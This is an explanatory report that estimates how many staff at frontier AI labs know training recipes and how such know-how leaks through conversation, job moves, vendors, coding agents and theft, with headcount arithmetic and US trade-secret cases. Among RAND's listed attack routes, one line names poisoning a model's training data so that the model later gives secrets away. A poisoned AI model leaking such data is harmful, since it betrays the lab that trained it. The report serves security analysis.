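# How many employees know a frontier training recipe, and whether widely held secrets can be kept

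## What a training recipe is and what it means to know one

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its *weights*. Training sets these weights. The developer starts from random values, feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. This stage, pre-training, uses most of the computing power. A shorter stage on more selective text follows. In post-training, the developer then teaches the model to carry out tasks, often through *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

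The *training recipe* is the know-how used to produce a model's weights, which covers the model's design, the mixture of data, the training settings and the post-training methods. An unpublished technique that makes a model better or cheaper to train is an *algorithmic secret*, and a recipe contains many of them. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep most of this know-how to themselves, yet hundreds or thousands of their employees may know some of it. Whether such a widely shared secret can be kept depends on how many people know it, how likely each of them is to pass it on, and how long it must stay secret. These quantities are hard to interpret without a definition of what it means to know a recipe.

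### The parts of a recipe

Some developers still publish reports that give an idea of what others withhold. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six models together with their training data, code and logs. The team's largest model has 375 billion parameters (individual weights).

A model's architecture is the number of layers it has, how wide they are and what each one computes. For the K2 flagship, it fits in one column of a table. The model has 61 layers, represents each token by 6,144 numbers, and in all but the first three layers sends each token through eight of 192 small sub-networks, called experts. For three of its smaller models, the team copied the depth, width and number of attention heads from Qwen3, an earlier published family. A person who has seen such a column a few times can write it down from memory.

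Other architectural choices are easy to describe but hard to implement. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a change to the connections that carry information from one layer to the next. The matrix that mixes the signal must have non-negative entries, with every row and column summing to one, so that the signal cannot grow uncontrollably as it passes through the layers. Implementing this took about a page of equations, a normalising loop of 20 passes, and special low-level code to limit the overhead.

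Next comes the data mixture, meaning the sources and the share of each. Here too, a valuable decision can be stated briefly. The K2 Team chose its proportions by the benchmark scores it predicted for a full-size run rather than by the scores of small trial models, which led it to a mix heavy in web text. Producing the data involves more detail. Other models wrote about 10 trillion of the tokens. To get varied programming exercises, the team combined 1,304 textbook algorithms with random snippets from 57 million Python files and random style settings, which yielded 259 million tasks. It also learned things that would be hard to guess, such as that questions about prime numbers made up 4% of its mathematics problems but caused 59% of the answers on which one of its helper models ran out of space. DeepSeek-AI's abstract, by contrast, describes more than 32 trillion "diverse and high-quality"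 tokens, which would not help a competitor.

The optimiser settings govern how fast the weights change during training. For the K2 flagship they occupy two rows of a table, one for each phase of pre-training: about 34 million tokens per batch, a peak learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, a weight decay of 0.073 and a few more numbers. Behind the row stands a scaling rule. The team found that the best learning rate η falls roughly with the square root of the number N of parameters in use for each token:

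η ∝ 1/√N

If η is the learning rate and N is the number of active parameters in billions, η√N stays between 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ and 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ for all six models. So an outsider who knew only the rule and that constant could set the learning rate for a model with 100 billion active parameters at about 7 to 9 × 10⁻⁵ and skip most of the search. The search is the expensive part. To choose one number, the batch size, the team trained small models at three widths, with two batch sizes per width and nine learning rates per combination, and then halved its planned batch size.

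Reinforcement learning is also simple to summarize but takes a lot of work to carry out. The K2 Team trained five separate experts from its flagship, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining when appropriate. Each expert practised in *environments* such as a sandboxed computer, a search engine or a simulated user, and a *verifier* scored the outcome. The team then merged the five into one model by combining their weights, which took a few minutes. DeepSeek-AI also trained an expert per domain, but then trained a single model to imitate them all. Either plan can be stated in a sentence, but the environments and verifiers take much more to describe. Eight of the code repositories that the K2 Team released are for building data and tasks for the later stages of training.

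*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, describes the same range, from a tuning trick that a person can convey in a few sentences of conversation to a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code.

Some of the know-how is not written down in prose or code. Late in the first phase of the K2 flagship's pre-training, its loss (the measure of prediction error) jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. When the team restarted from the nearest saved copy, the loss jumped again at almost the same step in five of the six attempts that got that far. Going back some 3,500 steps worked. About a thousand steps later, the run restarted more than forty times from a single saved copy before a deeper rewind got it past the problem. The team leaves it to an engineer to decide how far to rewind, and an engineer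 who has handled a few such episodes takes that judgement to the next job.

### Degrees of knowing

These examples suggest three degrees of knowing a recipe. A person may know the general idea ("train one expert per domain, then merge them"), the working details of one part (the constants, the prompts, what failed), or enough to rebuild the whole. Probably very few people, if any, know enough to rebuild a modern recipe, since the K2 recipe alone spans 17 repositories and 58 training runs.

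The number of people who know a recipe depends heavily on how much of it they must know. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists by task the 43 people who built a South Korean language model: 18 in model engineering, 20 in data engineering, two in computing infrastructure and three in business and compliance. All 43 presumably knew the main ideas. If the work was divided as cleanly as the list suggests, about 20 knew the data work in detail and 18 knew the model. The number who could have rebuilt everything alone is unknown and may be zero. So 43, 20 and zero are all fair answers to how many people knew this modest project's recipe. Five of the 43 had changed affiliation by the time the report appeared, so a count of current staff would miss them.

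The middle degree matters most for the question of leaks. A *holder* here is anyone who knows enough of a recipe to help an outsider reproduce a valuable part of it. Who counts as a holder depends on the outsider as well as the insider. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen recipe is valuable only to an actor with the computing power, data and engineers to use it. A strong rival may need only the idea. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chatbots follow instructions. An adversary who had obtained its core techniques before publication would have gained no model, but could have improved every model it trained afterwards. A weaker outsider would need much more help, so fewer insiders would know enough to count as holders.

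### Two formal definitions

RAND's report defines an *algorithmic insight* as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and knowledge that is already public, but includes tricks for running a finished model cheaply, which fall outside a training recipe. The report describes insights by six properties, listed in the table below. The first four concern how hard an insight is to protect, and the last two concern how much an adversary would want it. The properties come from RAND, but the answers in the table are inferences from the K2 recipe, treated as if it were secret.

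| Property | RAND's question | The learning-rate rule | The reinforcement-learning environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | How much information is it? | One line and a constant | Several code repositories |
| Access | Who needs it for their job? | The people who configure training runs | The builders of each domain's tasks and the people who run the training |
| Medium | Where does it live? | Settings files, notes, memory | Mostly code |
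| Observability | Can outsiders infer it? | Hardly | In part, from what the model does well |
| Transferability | Does it work elsewhere? | For other model sizes, under the same optimiser | For most models that can use tools |
| Shelf life | How long does it stay valuable? | Until the optimiser changes or others measure it | Until models find the tasks easy |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop said that the transformer, the design underlying nearly all current language models, is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call. The researchers also decline to match particular safeguards to particular kinds of insight, because a recipe exists at once in code, internal documents and the memory of the people who wrote it, and each form can be stolen in a different way.

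*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a background paper to the AI 2027 scenario, counts the employees who have *privileged access* to a lab's secrets. It ranks the lab's sensitive information from the past 30 days by usefulness, takes the top 20 kilobytes of plain text, and counts every employee authorised to see more than 10% of it. That threshold is 2 kilobytes, or a little over 300 English words. The threshold for a successful theft is even lower, at 1 kilobyte of the month's 10 most useful kilobytes.

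This definition makes a count possible in principle, and it reflects how little text a damaging leak needs. But nobody can produce the ranking, so any figure for privileged access is an estimate of a quantity that no lab measures. The definition also includes people who have permission but no understanding, such as an administrator who could open the right folder but never has. And because of the 30-day window, it excludes a researcher who left a few months ago and still remembers the recipe, though she remains a holder for as long as that recipe is worth copying. Dean's count therefore includes some people who don't know the recipe and misses some who do, and no one knows whether these errors cancel. Still, the definition is close to the middle degree of knowing, and he thinks the people it covers, about 1,000 at the leading US company, could probably reproduce secrets from memory.

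### A recipe compared with model weights

Weights and recipes are very different to guard, though discussions of AI security often treat them together. The K2 flagship's weights take up 758 gigabytes. Dean assumes 2 terabytes for a frontier model and compares that with 1 kilobyte of secrets a month. He describes the secrets as needing around a million times less bandwidth, but his own figures give a ratio of two billion. A company can restrict the connections leaving a data centre so that a file of terabytes cannot leave unnoticed, but this would not stop a paragraph from getting out.

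Only the know-how is small. The K2 Team's training data come to 21.6 terabytes, nearly thirty times the size of its flagship model's weights. An outsider who wanted a recipe that includes the data would have to copy more than someone stealing the weights, or obtain the pipelines that generate the data and pay for the computing to run them again.

Weights and algorithmic secrets differ in location as much as in size. An earlier RAND framework for protecting weights requires, from its second level up, that they be stored only on servers and never on laptops, which removes a whole class of attacks. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry task force on protecting AI labs against states, said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, though she expected that to end. She called algorithmic secrets much harder to secure, since one may be a couple of lines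 of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say these secrets are found on developers' hard drives, in documents and chat tools, and in the minds of researchers and executives, and doubt that a company could ever isolate them completely.

A thief can run stolen weights immediately, but they lose value as newer models appear. A stolen recipe is no use until the thief trains a model with it, but it helps with every model they train afterwards. Someone who has the weights can also work out some of the recipe's design choices from them.

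### What it means to keep a recipe

The claim that a lab "kept" its recipe is incomplete unless it specifies from whom and for how long. A usable definition is that a lab keeps a recipe from a given party for a given period if the party does not obtain enough from the lab during that period to reproduce a valuable part of the recipe.

A recipe may need to be kept from the public, a rival company or a state, and success against one is a poor guide to success against another. Keeping a recipe from the public requires only that nobody publishes it. A rival company can hire people who know the recipe and use what they remember without announcing it. States have the most resources. RAND ranks attackers in five classes, and in Dean's summary these run from an amateur with $1,000 and a few days, through a criminal syndicate or industrial spy with $1 million and several months, to the top operations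 of the most capable states, with $1 billion, about 1,000 people and several years. Everyone can tell that a recipe has leaked if a newspaper prints it, but if a foreign intelligence service copies it, the lab and historians may believe it stayed secret. Records of well-kept secrets are therefore better evidence that secrets can be kept from the public than that they can be kept from states.

A lab needs to keep a secret only while it has value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that an insight keeps its value for anywhere from weeks to years, until a better technique replaces it or someone else finds it independently. The K2 Team and DeepSeek-AI both published the plan of training one expert per domain and then unifying them, so any lab that had been guarding that plan lost its secret in 2026, even if none of its employees leaked it.

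## How many people know a recipe at a frontier lab

No frontier lab appears to have published a count of the people who know its recipe. The two widely cited figures are judgements, one by a former OpenAI researcher and one by a forecasting project. Outsiders can roughly check both against what they know about the size of the labs.

### The published estimates

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that "thousands of people" across the labs had access to the most important secrets. He thought that probably only dozens of people at any one lab needed the key implementation details of a given breakthrough, though more needed the basic idea. He gave no method for either figure. The figures are far apart because the first counts everyone with access and the second counts only people who needed the information for their work. By his account,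 the labs had almost no internal barriers in 2024, so many people could see secrets they didn't need.

Dean estimated that the leading US company had about 1,000 employees in 2024 and the leading Chinese one about 200. He expected the American team to double and the Chinese team to grow fivefold before security worries and automation led both to cut back. He also used 1,000 as the number of staff with broad access to algorithmic secrets and, as a stated assumption, the number who worked with model weights in their daily research. So he seems to treat the company, its research team and the people with access as roughly the same group. For 2026 he expected about 2,000 employees to have access to more than a tenth of each month's ten most important kilobytes. He polled security professionals for some of his other forecasts but cites no poll or count for these numbers.

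Aschenbrenner's estimate of thousands of people, divided among four or five labs, gives several hundred to 2,000 per lab, which is close to Dean's figure. This agreement is weak evidence because neither of them explains how he reached his number.

### How many people work at the labs

OpenAI and Anthropic are the easiest labs to estimate the size of from outside, because nearly all their employees work for a company that only does AI. Total headcount is of little use for estimating the size of Google's or Meta's AI lab, since most of their employees work on other products.

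In late 2023, The Information reported that OpenAI had more than doubled its staff within the year and Anthropic had more than tripled its own. *OpenAI*, an organisation chart on the same site (Palazzolo and Muppidi), listed more than 3,000 OpenAI employees in November 2025. In March 2026, Fortune relayed a Financial Times report that the company had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, with most of the hiring in product development, engineering, research and sales. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people with direct knowledge, and OpenAI did not immediately comment. The chart's July 2026 update (Palazzolo) still listed roughly 4,500, so either hiring had barely begun or the chart repeated an old number.

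For Anthropic, Palazzolo, in *Anthropic*, gave around 3,000 in May 2026. The company's prospectus for its stock-market listing allows a later estimate. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* lists revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up 1,206% on a year earlier, and revenue per employee of $6.6 million over the last 12 months. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives revenue of $4.59 billion for the whole of 2025. The rest is arithmetic:

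- The first nine months of 2025 brought in 33 ÷ 13.06 ≈ $2.53 billion.
- The last quarter of 2025 therefore brought in 4.59 − 2.53 ≈ $2.06 billion.
- The 12 months to September 2026 brought in 33 + 2.06 ≈ $35.1 billion.
- Dividing by $6.6 million per employee gives about 5,300 employees.

The same calculation for the previous year, when revenue per employee was $1.4 million, gives about 2,000 employees. Both results assume that Anthropic divided revenue by its headcount at the end of the period. If it used the average headcount over the year, the current number is higher, but a higher number fits badly with a figure of 3,000 as late as May. Steady growth from 2,000 to 5,300 would have put the company at about 3,700 by then, so the May figure may have been somewhat out of date.

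| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 | The Information |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 | The Information |
| September 2025 | | about 2,000 (calculated) | Mint, Financial Express |
| November 2025 | over 3,000 | | Palazzolo and Muppidi |
| March 2026 | about 4,500 | | Fortune |
| May 2026 | | about 3,000 | Palazzolo |
| July 2026 | about 4,500 | | Palazzolo |
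| September 2026 | | about 5,300 (calculated) | Mint, Financial Express |

If these numbers are right, at least six in ten of Anthropic's employees joined within the past year, so the company that held the September 2026 recipe was made up mostly of newcomers.

The headcounts provide a test of the two estimates. If OpenAI grew steadily between late 2023 and November 2025, it had about 1,100 employees in mid-2024 and about 1,500 at the end of that year. Dean's 1,000 people with broad access would then have been nearly the whole company in mid-2024, or two-thirds of it by the end of the year. That looks high, though less so for a company with few internal barriers. His 2,000 for 2026 is a little under half of 4,500, which is easier to believe.

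Aschenbrenner's claim that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets is harder to account for. By the same interpolation, Anthropic had about 500 employees in mid-2024, so the two companies together had about 1,600, including sales and office staff. If he is right, a large share of those thousands must have worked at Google, Meta and other companies.

The number of people who know a recipe probably grows more slowly than a lab's headcount. The number of Anthropic customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the 12 months to September 2026, according to Financial Express, and selling to and supporting them takes staff who never see a training run. Headcount is therefore an upper limit on the number of current staff who know the recipe, and it exceeds that number by more as the company matures.

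### Names on a technical report

Contributor lists in technical reports are another way to count the people who know a recipe. The South Korean A.X K2 project named 43 people by task. Such a list can include people who don't know the recipe and omit others who do.

A model's contributor list overstates how many people know the training recipe because it gives the same credit to people with very different knowledge. The A.X K2 list includes business staff as well as engineers. On a larger project, the list may include both the person who ran one safety test and the person who designed the data pipeline.

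The list is too short because it leaves out everyone who learned the recipe without building the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a research team can hold some trade secrets tightly, but that a lab must share many techniques with engineers and the staff who run its computer systems before anyone can apply them. They also note that an insight may be found in slideshows for the company's leadership. The list would omit an executive who saw those slides and a colleague who read the code out of curiosity. It may also omit people who invented a technique for an earlier model that the new model depends on. A lab also has a reason to leave names off if it worries that rivals will recruit the people listed.

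The A.X K2 list is still a useful low-end reference point, because forty technical people were enough to take a language model from data to finished product. A frontier lab runs far more experiments on far larger machines, but the know-how does not require thousands of people. When thousands know a recipe, most know it because the company grew around it or because nobody restricted their access.

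### One lab, step by step

OpenAI can serve as a worked example. Only the starting figure comes from reporting. Every later step is a guess, with a wide range because outsiders know little.

**All staff.** The reported figure is 4,500. If OpenAI has hired at an even pace towards 8,000 since March, it now has about 7,000.

**Technical staff.** No published figure gives the share of employees who are engineers or researchers. Three of the four areas where OpenAI planned to hire are at least partly technical, but many of the jobs may be in sales. If 40% to 60% of employees are technical, that is roughly 2,000 to 4,000 people. Most of them probably know some of the main ideas, much as an engineer at a car company knows which kind of battery the next model uses.

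The number of **people who can read the training code** depends on permissions that OpenAI does not disclose. If every engineer can open every repository, it is close to the whole technical staff. If only the teams that train models can, it may be a few hundred. A range of 500 to 2,500 allows for both, and Dean's 2,000 falls near its upper end. The group may also include security staff. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, said in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that its security team had grown to a few dozen people by February 2024. Anthropic had about 300 employees at the end of 2023, so roughly one in ten worked on security. Few of them would know the recipe.

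**People who know one part in detail.** These are the holders. Aschenbrenner's dozens per breakthrough give a way to estimate their number. Let B be the number of breakthroughs in a recipe, d the number of people who know the details of each, and k the number of breakthroughs that an average holder knows in detail. The number of different people is then

H = B × d ÷ k

The division by k matters because the same people belong to several groups. An engineer who knows how the lab sets its learning rate very likely also knows how it chose the batch size.

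| Case | B | d | k | Holders (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few breakthroughs, small groups | 10 | 24 | 3 | 80 |
| Middle | 20 | 36 | 2 | 360 |
| Many breakthroughs, large groups | 30 | 60 | 2 | 900 |

None of these inputs was measured. The range for B reflects how many separate decisions the published recipes contain, from the connections between layers to the reinforcement learning environments, and another reader could easily count 50. A more important weakness is that Aschenbrenner's dozens are people who *need* the details. In a company with loose internal rules, others will have picked them up, and d could be several times larger. The formula therefore gives a rough lower bound on how many people know the recipe, with the number who can read the training code as a rough upper bound.

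Perhaps nobody at a frontier lab could rebuild the whole recipe, and it seems very unlikely that more than a few dozen people could. The OpenAI organisation chart shows a little over 30 people with power at the company, and some of them have a wide view of the recipe without the details. Co-founder Greg Brockman, who according to Palazzolo spends most of his time writing code, may have both.

| Group at OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Estimate | Basis |
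|---|---|---|
| All staff | 4,500 to 7,000 | Reported figure, extended by the reported hiring plan |
| Technical staff | 2,000 to 4,000 | Guess at the share |
| Able to read the training code | 500 to 2,500 | Guess, with Dean's judgement inside the range |
| Know one part in detail | 100 to 900, more if access is loose | Formula with guessed inputs |
| Could rebuild the whole | 0 to 30 | Guess |

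A strong rival that needs only the idea could get it from most of the technical staff, some thousands of people. An outsider who needs working details has to find one of several hundred. The last row is less reassuring than it looks, because a thief does not need one person who knows everything. A data engineer and a model engineer from a project like A.X K2 could probably supply most of the recipe between them.

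Former employees add to every row except the first two. For illustration, if a tenth of the people who know a recipe leave each year and it stays worth copying for a year, there is about one former employee who knows it for every ten current ones. People do move in this industry. Palazzolo's charts include departures of senior technical and research leaders from OpenAI in recent years, and all seven of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

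### Outsiders who see part of a recipe

A lab also depends on other companies, and some of their staff see pieces of the recipe. The number of these people is even less certain than the number inside the lab.

Data vendors supply labs with examples, tasks and grading. A contractor who writes one programming exercise learns almost nothing about the recipe. The vendor's project manager, who sees the whole order, learns which skills the lab is training, how many tasks it wants of each kind and what counts as a good answer. This is a valuable part of the recipe when reinforcement learning depends on the quality of its environments. A vendor with thousands of contractors may therefore have only a handful of people who know this much, but they may work for several labs at once.

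The cloud and chip companies that supply the computers probably differ a good deal in how much of the recipe they know. A company that only rents out machines need not see what runs on them, although some of its administrators may be able to if the lab has not encrypted its work. A chip designer that wants its product to suit a customer's models has to learn something about how those models compute. According to Mint's summary of its prospectus, Anthropic has long-term purchase commitments and leases of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, and large contracts with Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, SpaceX, Advanced Micro Devices, Nscale, Lambda and Broadcom. Alphabet also competes with Anthropic through Google DeepMind.

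Software suppliers also hold copies of the recipe. Ladish describes a lab's attack surface as including its email, Slack messages, shared documents, code repository and outside software libraries. Very few of the suppliers' staff would know what to look for, so they are not holders in any useful sense. But the recipe is stored on their machines, and someone who breaks in may recognize it.

The F-35 fighter shows why the weakest firm in such a network matters. Many companies worked on the aircraft, and according to Ladish, Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure ones and used that access to reach others. The comparison is imperfect, because an aircraft maker has to give its suppliers drawings of the parts, while a lab can buy computing power without explaining its training methods. It applies best to data vendors, because a lab has to tell them what it wants.

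Outsiders may also have access to a lab's models without access to its recipe. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) mentions that in July 2025 a staff member of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Someone who can query an unreleased model may learn what it does well and guess how it was trained, but does not see the training code.

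### AI agents with access to the code

The labs' own AI systems now read and write much of the code that contains a recipe. The same article reported in August 2025 that internal systems increasingly had access to company codebases and training infrastructure. Mint, citing Anthropic's prospectus, reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

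Agents do not count as holders, and adding the number of running copies to the number of employees would give a meaningless total. Agents matter in three other ways.

AI agents make it easier to learn a recipe. Someone with permission to read a repository of tens of thousands of lines once needed weeks to understand it. With an agent that can read the same files, she can ask why the team chose a certain setting and get an explanation in minutes. Where access is loose, more of the people who can read the code come to know part of the recipe in detail. As agents improve, Dean's count by permission becomes a better description of who knows the recipe.

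Agents also create more copies of the recipe. An agent that edits training code has to load some of that code, and the session log may keep it, along with the engineer's instructions and the agent's account of its changes. Anyone who can read those logs can read parts of the recipe.

Finally, some of the know-how can end up in a model's weights. AI Frontiers describes "Gemini for Google", an internal coding assistant that Google trained on proprietary data. If a lab trains an assistant on the code it uses to train its models, someone who can use the assistant but can't open the repository might still get some of that code out of it. How much of the code such an assistant can reproduce accurately is an open question, and a lab could avoid the problem by leaving its most sensitive code out of the training data.

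Agents might also reduce the number of people who know a recipe. An engineer who submits 45 times as much code cannot know each line as well as before, so fewer people may be able to reproduce part of the recipe from memory, even as more people can look it up. Dean expects automation to let companies keep far fewer researchers close to their secrets. But reported hiring plans suggest that labs will add people in 2026.

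## How a recipe leaves with the people who know it

Some ways of stealing a recipe depend little on how many people know it. A hacker who breaks into a lab's servers through a software flaw needs only one flaw, whether the lab has 300 employees or 5,000. Other kinds of theft and leaks become more likely with each additional person who knows the recipe. Someone who knows it may say too much, move to another company, pass secrets on deliberately, or lose control of an account with access to the recipe files.

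### RAND's survey of the routes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogued 44 attack vectors, or distinct methods of getting at a secret, covering routes of both kinds. They had help from 20 experts, who judged which methods each of RAND's five classes of attacker could use. Ten of the experts attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten took part remotely. The researchers also interviewed eight experts at greater length.

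RAND's earlier study of model weights supplied 38 of the 44. The other six are specific to know-how, mostly because people can remember it, talk about it and leave it in view. They are:

- former employees, who carry secrets away with them
- elicitation, in which someone steers an innocent-looking conversation towards a secret
- watching or listening from outside a building
- watching or listening through devices planted inside it
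- reading over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later gives secrets away

Workshop participants consistently rated attacks that work by influencing people, known as human intelligence, as the most important category. The experts also thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and staff who fall for a deceptive message.

These ratings are opinions about which attacks are feasible, so they don't show how often those attacks happen. The panel also had much more expertise in security than in AI, with three participants specialising in human intelligence attacks and only one in AI research. Their ranking is therefore better evidence about how attackers work than about how much of a recipe an attacker could get from a conversation.

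### Casual talk

In conversation, people mostly share the general idea of a technique, perhaps with a number or a warning about what failed. That is enough to reveal something like the K2 Team's learning-rate rule, but not its reinforcement-learning environments.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give several reasons to expect employees to reveal secrets in conversation. AI research has a culture of openness, and researchers may not know which details their employer considers secret. People are also less guarded at conferences and the social events around them. An employee may never realise that a skilled questioner has drawn information out of them.

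Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that lab employees chattered at San Francisco parties, and that articles and rumours claimed to give extensive details of the labs' advances. He had worked at OpenAI, so he was in a position to know, but he was also arguing for much tighter security. His account dates from 2024, and nobody has measured how much of the gossip was accurate. A rival has to work out which rumours are true, and with enough computing power it can test some of them on small models, at least where the technique makes a visible difference at that scale.

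More people can also leak ideas by talking than by the other routes, because anyone who knows a main idea can let it slip, including technical staff who don't know any part of the recipe in detail.

A lab would almost never notice a leak through conversation, because talking leaves no record on its systems. It might later see a rival's model improve in a familiar way, but the rival could have found the same technique independently.

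### Job moves

A researcher who changes employer takes everything she remembers with her, even if she does nothing wrong. The leading labs constantly recruit from one another. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes several moves in 2026. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google for OpenAI in the same month that the Nobel laureate John Jumper left it for Anthropic. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up Thinking Machines Lab within a year, reportedly to return to OpenAI. Meta spent heavily on recruiting well-known researchers, and several soon left, some for OpenAI.

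Pay is part of why researchers leave. Some want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before the companies go public, and some expect AI to erode their bargaining power. Researchers also told Axios that they cared about access to computing power and influence over what a lab builds. Aschenbrenner's well-known example of a Chinese lab offering $100 million to someone who knows the recipe was hypothetical.

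No frontier lab appears to publish the rate at which its researchers leave, and the rate can't be worked out from famous departures, so any figure is an assumption. Ten per cent a year is a convenient one. As a very rough check, five of the 43 A.X K2 contributors (12%) had moved on. If 1,000 people at a lab each know part of its recipe and 10% leave each year, the lab loses about 100 of them annually.

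| Holders at the lab | 5% leave each year | 10% leave | 20% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (low estimate for OpenAI) | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 360 (middle case) | 18 | 36 | 72 |
| 1,000 (Dean's figure for 2024) | 50 | 100 | 200 |

What leavers know between them matters more than how many leave. In the middle case, 36 people know the details of each breakthrough. If departures are spread evenly, three or four of those 36 leave every year. A lab can keep nine-tenths of its staff each year, and almost every part of its recipe can still be known to someone who has left.

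Some of the people who leave start companies, return to universities or stop working instead of joining a rival. If half of the 100 who leave each year were spread evenly across five competitors, each competitor would gain about ten people a year who know part of this lab's recipe. The lab also hires people who know parts of its competitors' recipes. Job moves therefore spread recipes among the leading labs more than they put any one lab at a disadvantage. A foreign state gains much less from these moves, unless leavers join a company within its reach.

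An employee who leaves for another lab can bring the idea behind a technique, the approximate settings and the reasons for them, though she cannot reproduce tens of thousands of lines of code from memory. She also knows which experiments failed, which may save her new colleagues months of work. Because she is there to answer questions and correct mistakes, her new employer may get a working version of the technique even though she brought no files. Her knowledge goes out of date as her old lab changes its recipe.

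The old lab knows that she has left and usually knows where she went, but it cannot see what she tells her new colleagues.

### What a leaver may lawfully use

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue over the theft of its trade secrets. Information counts as a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A former employee who learned a trade secret in confidence may not disclose or use it without permission. Courts have generally treated memorised secrets the same way as copied ones, so a former employee who took no files can still be liable.

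A former employee may use her general skill and experience, including what she gained in her old job, and anything that has become public. Competitors may also discover the recipe for themselves or work it out from a product they obtained honestly.

An employee's skill is hard to separate from a lab's trade secrets. The constant in a lab's unpublished learning-rate rule looks like a trade secret, while an engineer's sense of how far to rewind a training run after its loss jumps looks more like skill. It is even harder to stop employees from using what they know about failures. A company might claim a list of failed experiments as a trade secret, but a court can't make a researcher forget that an approach failed, and she is unlikely to propose it at her next job.

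The Act also limits what judges can do in advance. A judge may order someone not to use particular secrets, but may not bar her from a job merely because of what she knows. Any conditions on her employment must rest on evidence that she threatens to misuse the secrets.

A company could avoid some of these difficulties with a non-compete clause, which bars a leaver from working for rivals for a set period. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, makes these clauses void with a few exceptions, such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 the state has also barred employers from trying to enforce them there, even if the employee signed in another state. California's courts have rejected the argument that a company may block a move because the employee would inevitably use its secrets. A researcher can therefore leave one San Francisco lab on Friday and start at another on Monday, but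 she is still bound by her promise of confidentiality.

A simple formula gives the size of the effect. Let H be the number of holders, r the share who leave each year, S the number of years for which the recipe keeps its value, and c the length of the non-compete in years. The number of former holders who are free to work for a rival while their knowledge is still valuable is

F = H × r × (S − c)

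as long as S is greater than c. With 1,000 holders, 10% leaving and a recipe that stays valuable for 18 months, F is 150 without a non-compete and 50 with a one-year clause. If the recipe loses its value within a year, the clause reduces F to zero. The calculation assumes that people obey the clause and that they leave as often as before. Even then, a non-compete would do nothing about casual talk or deliberate spying.

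The ban on non-competes has also shaped the industry whose companies now worry about leaks. Without it, a strict non-compete might have delayed the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic.

Companies are left with contracts and checks on departing staff. In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, the lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk advise AI companies to monitor valuable employees who are selling shares or interviewing elsewhere, require sworn statements when people leave, and have new hires certify that they have brought nothing confidential. These measures are good at catching copied files but do little to stop people from taking what they remember to a new employer.

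### Departures that reached the courts

The AI cases in US courts mostly concern people who allegedly took files as well as what they remembered. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has brought two of them. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had stolen trade secrets. The court found that xAI was likely to succeed and issued a temporary restraining order against him, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*. That finding was preliminary and doesn't establish that Li stole anything.

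In September 2025, xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that eight former employees had taken source code for its Grok chatbot and other confidential information when they moved to OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. According to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*, she found that xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the employees to steal, or that they used stolen secrets once they worked there.

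xAI filed a new version in March, and Lin dismissed it in June without permission to amend it again. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, she held that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. She never decided whether the eight employees had taken anything. Her ruling concerned what xAI had alleged about OpenAI, and on that point it gives labs considerable freedom to recruit from rivals and discuss what the recruits did before.

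If the case had continued, xAI would have needed to prove that OpenAI used the secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* suggests that this might have been the harder problem, since a company would have to show that a particular file or method had shaped a rival's model. This would be difficult for something like a stolen learning-rate rule, which leaves no obvious mark on a finished model.

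Apple is suing, alleging that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, which would be between 6% and 9% of OpenAI's estimated staff.

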